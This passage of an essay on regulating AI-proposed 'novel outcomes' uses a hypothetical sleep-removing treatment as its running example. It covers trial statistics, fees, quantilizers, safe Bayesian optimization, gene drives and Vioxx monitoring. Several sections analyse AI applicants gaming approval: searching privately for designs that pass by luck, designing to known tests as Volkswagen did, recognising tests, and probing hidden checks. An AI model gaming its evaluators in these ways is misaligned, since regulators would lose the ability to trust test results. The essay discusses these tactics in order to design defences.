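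If 3,000 people take a treatment and none die, the true death rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. At that rate, giving it to 30 million people would kill nearly 30,000 of them.

The rule of three requires n separate cases, and a social question may have few of them, as the earlier trials of nurses showed. If 20 hospitals use the sleep treatment and none begins to demand 70-hour weeks, up to 14% of hospitals might still do so. If one country gave up sleep without disaster, that alone would not rule out a disaster rate of up to 95% among similar countries. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three does not work as an approximation for a single case. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 countries without a disaster.

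Nobody would seriously put the risk at 95%, because people know something from history and economics about how societies respond to change. The trial adds very little to that knowledge. A pass mark for effects on a whole society therefore has to depend partly on an argument about how those effects would arise, and a capable AI applicant may be better at such arguments than the reviewers.

The regulator could use its own record as evidence instead. If it had approved 30 novel outcomes without a disaster, the rule of three would put the disaster rate at no more than about 10%. But this assumes the next proposal resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true if a more capable system designed it.

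### A million harmful designs

The FDA's traditional requirement of two successful trials protects patients well against ineffective drugs that pass by luck. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, calculate that 250 of 10,000 inert substances would pass one trial by chance, but only 6 would pass two.

They still wanted one trial to be the default. They argue that developers now rarely test inert substances, because laboratories study how a drug works and researchers can check whether it changes the body as intended. They add that a second trial helps little if both have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. But they would consider asking for more trials if a drug's mechanism was unclear or its trial measured only a short-term result. Both would probably be true of the sleep treatment's social effects. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy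 Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* also reports a concern that even one large trial may miss some risks of a drug meant for a very large population.

Prasad and Makary's argument is reasonable when scientific understanding determines which candidates reach a trial. It is much weaker when an applicant searches for anything that will pass. Suppose an AI system produces a million harmful designs, and each faces two independent tests with a false-pass rate of 2.5%. The expected number that pass is

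1,000,000 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 625.

A third test would leave about 16, and a fourth would probably leave none.

An applicant could do most of the search through a million designs privately, with simulated patients, and submit only the best, although no regulator would run a million trials on people. The applicant can use a simulation to pick out designs whose harm would come too late for the real trial to detect, but not to predict which real trial will have a lucky result. If one design in 1,000 has such delayed harm, about 1,000 of the million could pass however many times the regulator repeated the same trial.

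### Making worthless applications unprofitable

A regulator can also discourage bad proposals before anyone submits them. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a company that knows its drug does not work. A trial costs C, approval would earn the company R, and a useless drug passes with probability α. The company's expected gain from a trial is

αR − C.

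An applicant with a worthless product has a financial reason to apply unless the test's false-pass rate (α) is at most the cost of the trial (C) divided by the profit from approval (R). If the trial costs $50 million and approval would bring $1 billion in profit, the limit is 5%. If the trial costs only $50,000, the limit falls to 0.005%.

Bates and colleagues estimated what a company could expect to gain from a $50 million test of a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules.

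| What the company needs for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval earns $1 billion | If it earns $10 billion | If it earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

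The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but aducanumab won approval after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

Bates and colleagues criticize the proposal to vary the pass mark by disease because it doesn't account for these incentives. If the false-pass rate for pancreatic cancer drugs were 27.8%, a $50 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average whenever approval earned more than about $180 million. A threshold that is best for the drugs that companies submit now could therefore lead them to submit much worse drugs.

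The calculation leaves out other deterrents. Insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company that bluffs may lose the regulator's trust. Companies seldom know that a drug is useless, although they have many abandoned candidates they could try again. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the share of bad approvals depends on how willing applicants are to take risks. Applicants can also change the size of their trials in response to the rules. In a model from *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a looser threshold can make an applicant less likely to pass if the cost of recruiting rises faster than the expected revenue.

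AI applicants would probably be harder to deter. They could make designs very cheaply, and a trial of a software product might cost little more than the design. An AI system trained to get proposals approved might also pursue approval for its own sake, whatever a trial costs. In that case, the regulator would have to deter the sponsor who let the system apply.

A regulator could deter worthless applications by charging a fee. With two independent tests and a possible profit of $1 billion, a worthless application has an expected return of $625,000, so a fee of at least that much would remove the incentive to apply. A deposit that the regulator returned on approval would be fairer. The sponsor of a good proposal with an 80% chance of passing each test would get the deposit back 64% of the time, while the sponsor of a worthless one would almost never get it back. The size of the fee or deposit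 should depend on the expected profit. Otherwise, proposals that would help the public but earn little might never find a sponsor.

### Applicants who choose when to stop

An applicant can also exploit a trial by watching the results and stopping when they look good. Even a useless treatment will look better on some days than on others, so someone who runs an ordinary test every week has much more than a 2.5% chance of passing at some point.

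Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to deter worthless applications even when applicants can stop whenever they like. They score the evidence so that a worthless product's score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and can play only fair or losing games. The chance that this score ever reaches some level a is at most 1/a, so a worthless product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

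The regulator can promise a series of rewards, r₁, r₂ and so on, for reaching the levels a₁, a₂ and so on. Worthless applicants cannot expect to profit if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

Suppose a trial of the sleep treatment costs $50 million. The regulator could let the sponsor earn up to $400 million from a small market when the score reached 20, and another $30 billion when it reached 1,000. In millions of dollars, 400/20 + 30,000/1,000 = 50, which equals the cost of the trial, so the rewards just meet the condition.

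This suits staged approval well, because an early gate with a small reward can accept moderate evidence without attracting bluffers. The regulator would need the power to limit profits, which the FDA lacks. The score would also have to measure the harm that matters, since a treatment that causes damage after ten years could score well in the first two.

### The optimizer's curse

An honest applicant can still choose badly. Suppose it estimates the value of many options, and its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will usually have overestimated that option, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

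Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, describes a choice among ten options. Five are each worth $10, and their estimates are typically off by about $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by about $100. An applicant that picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time. On average, the highest estimate among the five losing options will be about $96.

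The curse therefore favors poorly understood options whose value is hard to estimate. It also grows with the number of designs searched. Among equally worthless designs, the best-looking of ten will seem about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. A result only has to be about two standard deviations above zero to pass the usual 2.5% test.

The standard remedy is to discount uncertain estimates. If true values have a variance of τ² and the errors have a variance of σ², the applicant should believe only a fraction

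τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of the difference between an estimate and the average. With τ = 10 and σ = 100, that is about 1%, so an option that looked $96 better than average would get credit for less than $1. Arbital objects that this works only if the applicant knows both variances. A wide search may find the options for which it has them wrong.

The optimizer's curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the true values and the estimates follow a simple bell-shaped pattern and rise together, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it will probably turn out worse than estimated. A bad choice is more likely when the worst options are also the most uncertain, or when extremal Goodhart breaks the connection between the measure and the goal.

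### Designing to the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to help them pass laboratory emissions tests. When the software detected test conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

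Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an optimizer could produce a similar design without anyone intending it. If a search rewards both low emissions in the laboratory and performance on the road, a car that behaves differently in the two places will score better than one that behaves the same in both. Similarly, if the AI system that designed the sleep treatment had the dates of the nurses' examinations, it might choose a dosing schedule that left the nurses healthiest in those weeks.

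AI models sometimes recognize tests as well, as METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach suggests.

### Independent and undisclosed tests

A regulator could require the sponsor to finalize its design and then have an independent team test it in a new trial. The luck that made a design look best doesn't carry over to new results, so a worthless design that came first among a million by chance has only the usual 2.5% chance of passing.

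An independent team that follows the same published plan will miss the same harms. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars succeeded both because they did not work for the company and because they measured the same pollution under different conditions. For the sleep treatment, an independent team might visit nurses on dates the sponsor did not know, or interview colleagues the sponsor had not chosen.

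Undisclosed tests make it harder for a sponsor to design for particular measurements. Suppose the regulator has a large pool of possible checks, and a harmful design would pass 90% of them. If the regulator picks 20 at random after the sponsor has fixed the design, the chance that it passes all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 checks it is about 0.5%. This works only if some checks in the pool can detect the harm, so secrecy doesn't help if nobody has thought of a way to measure it.

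Secrecy also has drawbacks. Applicants should know what counts as harm, because otherwise the regulator could refuse a proposal for any reason it liked. The law could state the harms and the pass mark while the regulator keeps the particular measurements secret. Volunteers would have to agree beforehand to the range of checks they might face.

Each decision can also reveal something about the hidden tests. Even if an applicant learns only whether it passed, 20 applications have 2^20 possible patterns of results, just over a million, so in principle a well-chosen series of proposals could distinguish among that many possible tests. The regulator could slow this down by replacing the tests regularly and limiting how often each applicant may apply.

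### Capping applications

A cap on submissions also limits how often worthless proposals pass by chance. If each sponsor can submit ten proposals a year, and a worthless one has a 0.0625% chance of passing, a sponsor that submits only worthless proposals will get one through about every 160 years on average. The cap would have to cover related companies together, since a sponsor could otherwise create a new company for every ten proposals.

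Alternatively, the regulator could make the test stricter as the number of applications grew. To keep the total chance of any false approval below 5% across 1,000 worthless applications, it could allow each a false-pass rate of 0.005%. A trial at 0.005% needs only about 2.9 times as many participants as one at 2.5%, assuming the usual statistical test and an 80% chance of passing a good proposal in both cases.

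Strict thresholds therefore protect against luck with acceptable drawbacks. But neither strict thresholds nor a cap on submissions can do much about a private search, because the applicant may examine a million designs and submit only the ten most likely to pass. The regulator could ask how many designs the applicant had considered, but it would need access to the applicant's computers to check the answer.

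### Quantilizers

A more direct remedy is to limit the search itself. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution, a list of options with a probability for each, such as the designs human experts would normally propose. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random according to their original probabilities, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

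The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) implies that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let P(x) be an option's original probability, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(x) the harm it would do. Then Q(x) is at most P(x)/q, so

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P.

Suppose one in 100,000 proposals by human experts would cause a disaster. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one with each choice, even if its measure of success were completely wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone searching for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one every time.

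The bound requires h to be zero or positive for every option, so reviewers cannot subtract an option's benefits from its harm. It also covers only a single choice, and after 1,000 choices like those in the example, the limit on the expected number of disasters is one. Finally, it assumes that the harm from an option does not depend on how often the system chooses it, which may be false of a new way of living.

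The hardest requirement to meet is a base distribution that people know to be safe. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a distribution would come from. Human experts would almost never propose to abolish sleep, so a quantilizer based on their proposals would almost never propose it either. If the designers added many unfamiliar proposals to the base distribution, nobody would know its expected harm, so a bound of 1/q times that harm would not guarantee safety.

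Some AI safety researchers also consider the loss of performance too great. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making a system optimize less strongly would restrict all its planning and probably not be worth the lost performance. The paper presents training a system without rewarding it for distant results as more promising. A system trained that way would have had less practice at planning a series of steps to pass a trial. A weaker search might also be acceptable if the restriction applied only to novel outcomes, where even a brilliant design is of little use if nobody can evaluate it.

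For the sleep treatment, a quantilizer would be most useful after people had decided to allow a limited trial. Doctors could list the doses and schedules they considered reasonable, and the system could pick one from the best tenth. The regulator would need to make sure the sponsor ran it only once. If the sponsor ran it 1,000 times and kept the highest-scoring result, the limit on expected harm would rise from ten times that of the doctors' list to 10,000 times.

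## Choosing how large the next step may be

A proposal that passes one gate goes on to a larger trial, and somebody has to decide how much larger. After a trial with 200 nurses, the sleep treatment could go to 300 people or to a city of three million. If the steps are too large, the early trials protect hardly anyone, but if they are too small, people may wait decades for something good.

### The step-by-step principle

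Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism into the environment must send a risk assessment to a national authority and wait for its consent. The preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each step only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that it will not endanger health or the environment. A modified maize might move from a sealed greenhouse to one isolated plot, then to several open fields. Before it goes on sale, it must have passed field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

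The directive's reasons for caution also apply to many novel outcomes. Living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. Legislators also exempted certain older techniques with a long safety record, much as a familiarity constraint does not restrict familiar outcomes.

The principle covers when a regulator should take the next step, but not how large that step should be. Similarly, the 3+3 rule for cancer drugs is a way to determine whether to raise a dose, and it doesn't specify by how much.

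### A rule for the length of a step

Computer scientists have developed a more exact version, known as safe Bayesian optimization. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best of many options while trying never to test an unacceptable one. One example in the paper was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful.

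SafeOpt starts with at least one option that people already know to be acceptable. It also needs an acceptable level h, a way to measure the distance d between two options, and a number L, which is the most that an option's value can change per unit of distance. After testing an option, it calculates a lower bound ℓ, a figure that the option's true value is very unlikely to fall below. It then admits any untested option for which

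ℓ − L × d ≥ h.

The left side is the worst value the untested option could have if ℓ and L are right. The longest permitted step is therefore (ℓ − h)/L.

Suppose L is 2 and the acceptable level is 0. A tested option with a lower bound of 1 admits every option within a distance of 0.5. If its lower bound is only 0.1, it admits options within 0.05.

Testing a newly admitted option can allow the algorithm to admit others. In each round, SafeOpt considers the options that might be the best and those that might allow it to admit more, and it tests the one with the most uncertain outcome. Some trials therefore serve mainly to find out whether later ones would be safe. Sui and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, the algorithm will very probably never test an unacceptable option and will eventually find one nearly as good as any it can reach.

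One test of SafeOpt used a set of film ratings, with the average rating as the acceptable level. For one user, the test started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the top score. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the acceptable level. An ordinary algorithm with no safety rule recommended a more varied selection, but its fourth film was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below that level. In a second test, on records of 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, the ordinary algorithm also chose unacceptable settings fairly quickly, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe range.

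SafeOpt's rule is attractive for a regulator facing an AI applicant because it covers every option within the permitted distance, including the worst. A pass mark judges a single proposal, so an applicant can search for one that passes by luck. Under SafeOpt's rule, an optimizer could search all the permitted options without finding a harmful one, as long as value changed no faster than L. But if value changed faster than L in even a few unusual directions, a wide search would probably find those directions.

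### Why expansion stalls

Suppose the sleep treatment comes in many strengths, and x is the number of hours of sleep it removes each night. Ordinary life, with x = 0, has a value of 1. At first, each hour removed lowers the value by 1 because people become slightly groggy, so the value is 1 − x. L is still 2 and the acceptable level is still 0.

Each step covers half the time remaining before one hour, when the treatment would stop being acceptable. The first step can be half an hour. The value there is 0.5, so the next step can be only a quarter of an hour, and the one after that an eighth. After ten steps the trial is within four seconds of the limit, which it will never cross.

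Now suppose the grogginess comes from sleeping too little, and the full treatment cures it by removing the need for sleep. At x = 8 the value might be 3, far better than ordinary life. SafeOpt would never reach x = 8, because every path from zero to eight hours passes through strengths whose value is below the acceptable level. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that no safe algorithm with the same information can be sure of finding the best option overall. The method in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only the best option within the reachable set.

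Real trials would stall earlier, because nobody can measure value exactly. To show that an option is acceptable, researchers need a margin of error smaller than its true value. Margins of error usually shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so a trial of an option with a true value of 0.1 would need about 100 times as many people as a trial of one with a true value of 1, and the step it justified would be one-tenth as long.

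### What the rule takes for granted

Researchers need the right value of L before the first trial begins. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that they cannot safely estimate it by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. If they guess too low, some steps will be too long. If they guess twice the true figure, every step will be half as long as it could have been.

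Fiedler and colleagues also found that programmers had been using a convenient fixed margin instead of properly calculating the lower bound. To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test problem, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unacceptable option. They proposed a version whose safety depends on fewer technical assumptions but still requires L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) criticizes methods of this kind, arguing that L can be just as hard to estimate as the quantity they eliminate.

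There may be no correct L for a social outcome. The rule assumes that similar options have similar values, but a society can change abruptly, and no value of L is large enough to describe a sudden jump. For example, a hospital with a few sleepless nurses might keep its usual shifts, but abolish short shifts once it had enough of these nurses to cover every night. Adding one more nurse could then greatly change what working there is like.

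*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that SafeOpt also treats harm as immediate. The hepatitis drug fialuridine seemed tolerable until the thirteenth week, so before then SafeOpt would have wrongly judged it safe. A regulator could wait after each step until the slowest plausible harm would have appeared, but if that took 20 years, five steps would take 100 years.

The world would change in that time. A sleepless workforce might be welcome in a town that is short of staff but ruinous in the same town during a recession. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) explains that SafeOpt and its early successors assumed a safe option would stay safe. It adapts the method to changing conditions, though *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes the problem as still under-explored.

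A measure of distance may be the hardest of these to supply. One plan might remove an hour of sleep from each of 8,000 people, and another might remove all eight hours from 1,000. Both remove 8,000 hours a night, so by that measure they are equally far from ordinary life. The first plan is further away if distance means the number of people affected, and the second if it means how strange any one person's life becomes. An AI system seeking approval could search for whichever measure made its proposal look close. Reviewers could prevent this by choosing several measures before seeing any proposals and always using the one that permitted the shortest step.

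The number of features matters too. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes safe Bayesian optimization as successful in real-world applications but limited to a few parameters. The license imagined earlier for variations of the sleep treatment already had ten features.

### Crossing a gap

Baumann and colleagues' GoSafe method can reach a good region beyond a bad one. They designed it for robots, whose operators can watch a trial and intervene. The robot first explores nearby options, as SafeOpt does, and learns which positions a known safe program can rescue it from. It then tries options that may be unsafe, and switches to the safe program before it reaches a position it could not recover from. In experiments with a motor-driven pendulum, this let the method search beyond its original safe region.

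A regulator could do something similar with the sleep treatment by giving the full strength to a few volunteers and skipping the intermediate strengths that cause grogginess. That step would completely change the volunteers' lives but would be small overall, because everyone else's would stay almost the same. Drug trials often work this way. However, the method depends on noticing harm early and being able to undo the step, which isn't always possible. Some patients kept getting worse after researchers stopped giving them fialuridine.

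Experience with a related problem can also help. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from earlier tasks to identify safe regions that are not connected to the starting point. For the sleep treatment, researchers might study the few people who naturally need much less sleep than average. But these people grew up that way and live among people who sleep more, so they would provide better evidence about the treatment's medical effects than about its social ones.

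*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) changes what counts as acceptable by requiring each option to be not much worse than the existing practice would have been. This suits novel outcomes because people would naturally want to compare a sleepless year, for example, with the ordinary year they would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe that ordinary year, so it has to be estimated, with a margin based on how wrong similar estimates have been.

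Avery and colleagues' algorithm, which they tested mainly on a simulated chemical reaction and film ratings, may sometimes choose a bad option. The user sets the permitted rate of violations, which is 1% in their example of a blood-pressure drug. A small rate may be reasonable when each violation means that one patient's blood pressure is too high for a while. It would be much harder to accept if each trial involved a whole town, and it makes no sense for a step that includes an entire country, because there are too few countries to average the failures over.

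### Gene drives

Even a carefully limited first step can become a large one if the thing being tested spreads by itself, as a gene drive does. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains that a gene drive raises this to nearly 100%, so a modification can spread through a wild population even if scientists release only a few animals.

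Suppose a gene drive makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population, always passes to the offspring and does its carriers no harm. If the mosquitoes mate at random, the share of copies without the drive is squared in each generation. After n generations it is

0.99^(2^n).

The gene drive's share would rise from 1% to about 92% in eight generations and to more than 99% in nine. An ordinary gene would, on average, remain at 1%. Real drives spread less smoothly, particularly if designed to stop females from reproducing, but a regulator can still infer very little about the eventual effect from the size of the first release.

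Target Malaria, an international research group, is developing gene drives to reduce the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Caged populations have collapsed in its experiments. In 2026, UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reported that nobody had yet released a gene drive mosquito into the wild, though Target Malaria hoped to begin field trials by 2030.

*The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* summarizes the four phases that the World Health Organization recommends for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. Scientists begin with contained laboratory studies, then run a field trial confined by a physical or ecological barrier, such as a large cage or an isolated location. If the results are good enough, they run an open field trial. In the fourth phase, monitoring continues after public health programs start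 using the mosquitoes. Each phase requires a new risk assessment and authorization.

A gene drive that spreads indefinitely does not fit this sequence well. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, a scientific working group warned that such a drive would keep spreading after releases stopped and would be difficult to remove once established. The group therefore treated field testing as a continuum of expanding releases, without sharp boundaries between phases. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* concludes that laboratory safety testing and the risk assessment before the first confined field trial become especially important. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes the contained work, which moves from small cages to larger indoor environments that imitate natural conditions and uses mathematical models to predict how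 the drive would spread.

This means regulators must rely heavily on forecasts. European law requires field tests before a modified organism goes on sale, but for a gene drive of this kind the first open field test might amount to the full release. No number of indoor cage trials can reproduce conditions across a continent, so at some point a regulator would have to accept a step whose final size it could not control.

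Novel social outcomes can spread too, when people imitate each other or feel pressure to keep up. Suppose each person who adopts a new habit leads r others to adopt it, and each of them does the same. If r is less than 1, a trial with n people will eventually produce

n/(1 − r)

adopters. A trial with 200 people would end with 400 if r were 0.5 and 2,000 if r were 0.9. If r were 1 or more, the habit would spread until it ran out of people. For any outcome that can spread without the sponsor's help, a regulator should therefore want an upper limit on r before it worries about whether to begin with 200 people or 300.

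### Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 and moved toward gene drives through steps meant to be much safer. In 2019 it released sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. The next type also had no gene drive and was designed to produce mostly male offspring. According to Pulse Ghana's *Here’s why Capt. Traoré banned Bill Gates-backed ‘modified mosquito’ project*, the national biosafety and environmental agencies and a research ethics committee approved it, and one small release took place on August 11, 2025.

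Later that month the government halted the project, sealed the laboratories and ordered the remaining samples destroyed. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* reports that civil society groups had called the technology unpredictable and ethically troubling, and that critics objected to foreign scientists using Africans as test subjects. The military government was also trying to reduce foreign influence. UA.News lists the official reasons as biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria maintains that it followed national law throughout.

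Supporters of the project could fairly complain that the government had stopped a low-risk trial because of fears about a different mosquito. Malaria killed more than 16,000 people in Burkina Faso in 2023, so delay was harmful too. But the critics also had a reasonable point, because the small steps were meant to prepare for a large one. People who reject the final goal have little reason to approve even a safe first step. A sponsor that wants to abolish sleep should expect the same reaction to a trial that shortens it by half an hour.

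The government's order to seal the laboratories came after the release, but it was not too late because these mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If they had carried one, the order could not have contained the insects already outside, and the drive might have spread to neighboring countries that had not approved it.

Formal approval from three bodies did not settle who was entitled to decide. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* expects developers to discuss their plans with affected communities before applying to national regulators. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate these technologies. Questions about who decides, who pays for damage and who can stop a release are easier to answer before anything starts to spread.

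### Effects that appear only at scale

A small trial can mislead even if it is contained, because some effects depend on how many people take part. A program that helps unemployed people find jobs may work well for the first hundred, but if the number of vacancies stays the same, some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people.

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in France designed to measure this. The program offered help with finding work to young, educated job-seekers in 235 local labor markets, such as cities. The researchers first randomly chose what share of the eligible job-seekers in each place to assign to the program: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly selected the individuals.

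Places where nobody was assigned to the program show how job-seekers do without it. If people outside the program do worse than that in places where many others are in it, participants are probably taking jobs from them. An ordinary trial would count those jobs as a benefit, as in the earlier example of the nurses' overtime.

After eight months, unemployed people in the program were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those outside it. But the gains did not last, and Crépon and colleagues found that they had come partly at the expense of eligible workers who did not benefit from the program. This happened especially in weak labor markets and where job-seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The program seemed to have very little net benefit.

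### Varying the share who stop sleeping

The same design would suit the sleep treatment. Suppose 100 hospitals are far enough apart not to compete for staff. Each has 200 nurses who are willing to take the treatment, and 1,000 hours of paid overtime a week to share among them. The regulator randomly assigns 20 hospitals to each of five groups, which treat none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of these nurses. As before, a nurse who never sleeps gets four times as much overtime as one who sleeps.

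| Share of nurses treated | Weekly overtime for a nurse who never sleeps | Weekly overtime for a nurse who sleeps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.0 hours | 5 hours |
| 25% | 11.4 hours | 2.9 hours | 5 hours |
| 50% | 8.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 5 hours |
| 75% | 6.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 100% | 5.0 hours | – | 5 hours |

The treatment creates no overtime at any scale, but this would be harder to see in a small pilot than in a large one. If only ten nurses in each hospital took the tablets, they would get 17.4 hours of overtime each, and their colleagues would still have 4.3. The benefit would look enormous and the harm to others slight, and both impressions would be misleading about what happens when most nurses take part.

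The results could also help a regulator choose the next step. Suppose it decides that nurses who sleep must keep at least two hours of overtime. If s is the share of nurses treated, from 0 to 1, those who sleep get 5/(1 + 3s) hours. Their overtime falls fastest at the start, by 1.5 hours for every ten percentage points. Before the trial they have five hours, three above the minimum, so SafeOpt's rule would allow a first step to 20%. At that share they would have about 3.1 hours, and the rule would allow another 7.5 points.

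If the regulator had assumed that overtime would fall by only half an hour for every ten points, the rule would have let it go straight to 60%. The nurses who sleep would then have had 1.8 hours, less than the limit. Because the regulator would not know the true rate in advance, starting with several low shares, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, would be safer than running a full range of trials at once. The regulator could allow higher shares after seeing how quickly the losses grew.

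The French results suggest that the regulator should measure the effects more than once, since an early benefit may fade, and include places with high unemployment as well as prosperous ones. It should also remember that 100% means everyone eligible, not the whole population. Crépon and colleagues varied the share of eligible job-seekers, not of everyone in the labor market. In the town described earlier, 4,000 of 20,000 residents volunteered for the tablets, so even if every volunteer received them, four-fifths of the town would still sleep, and the trial could not show what would happen if most people stopped sleeping.

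Some places would have to stay at 0% throughout the trials. Avery and colleagues take a similar precaution when conditions are drifting, returning to the existing practice at every other step to keep their comparison up to date. For the sleep treatment, this could mean refusing the tablets to volunteers in the 0% towns for many years, even while people elsewhere seemed to be doing well.

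## Monitoring after approval and withdrawing what goes wrong

Some harm will appear only once an outcome is in wide use, however carefully a regulator chooses each step. The regulator then has to notice the harm and reverse its decision. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug regulator can remove a product from the market, which makes its approval reversible "at least in fact". But removing a drug only ends its sale and doesn't undo the injuries it has already caused, and the decision to remove it can take years.

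### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. Many doctors preferred it to older drugs for arthritis because it was gentler on the stomach. In June 2000 the agency received the results of a large trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

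FDA staff prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to ask for more safety trials, but it only required Merck to add precautions to the label. A warning about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the label in April 2002.

The decisive evidence against Vioxx came from a placebo-controlled trial testing whether the drug stopped growths in the bowel from coming back. Among about 2,600 patients, 45 on Vioxx and 25 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The trial stopped two months early, and Merck voluntarily withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. Merck had been promoting it in 80 countries, according to CMAJ (2004), a Canadian medical journal.

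American researchers later estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) estimate that it caused up to 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiplied the 80 million people who took the drug by the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. Their figure is probably too high, because patients in the trial could take Vioxx for up to three years, while many others took it for only weeks or months.

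### Whether monitors could have noticed sooner

Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that this reporting misses more than 90% of serious reactions. It is especially likely to miss side effects that are also common illnesses, because when a 74-year-old has a heart attack, her doctor has little reason to suspect her painkiller.

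Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether ordinary British medical records could have revealed the danger earlier. They found 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure. In one analysis, they compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This would have detected the danger two years after the drug's launch, more than three years before Merck withdrew it. In the other, they compared these patients with Vioxx users of similar age who had stayed well, which would have detected the danger three years after launch. The estimated increase in risk was 83% in the first analysis but 18% in the second.

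The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, but a monitor in 2001 would have had to check many of each. If it checked 100 safe drugs for ten kinds of harm each, and each check had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect 25 false alarms. It would then need further studies to find out which alarms were real, though that would still be faster than waiting for a trial of bowel growths.

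Medical records would be useful for monitoring some effects of the sleep treatment. Comparing a patient with her own past works best for sudden harms, such as a car crash. It would work badly for a marriage that weakens over ten years, and records of who takes the tablets would not identify colleagues who lose work as a result.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

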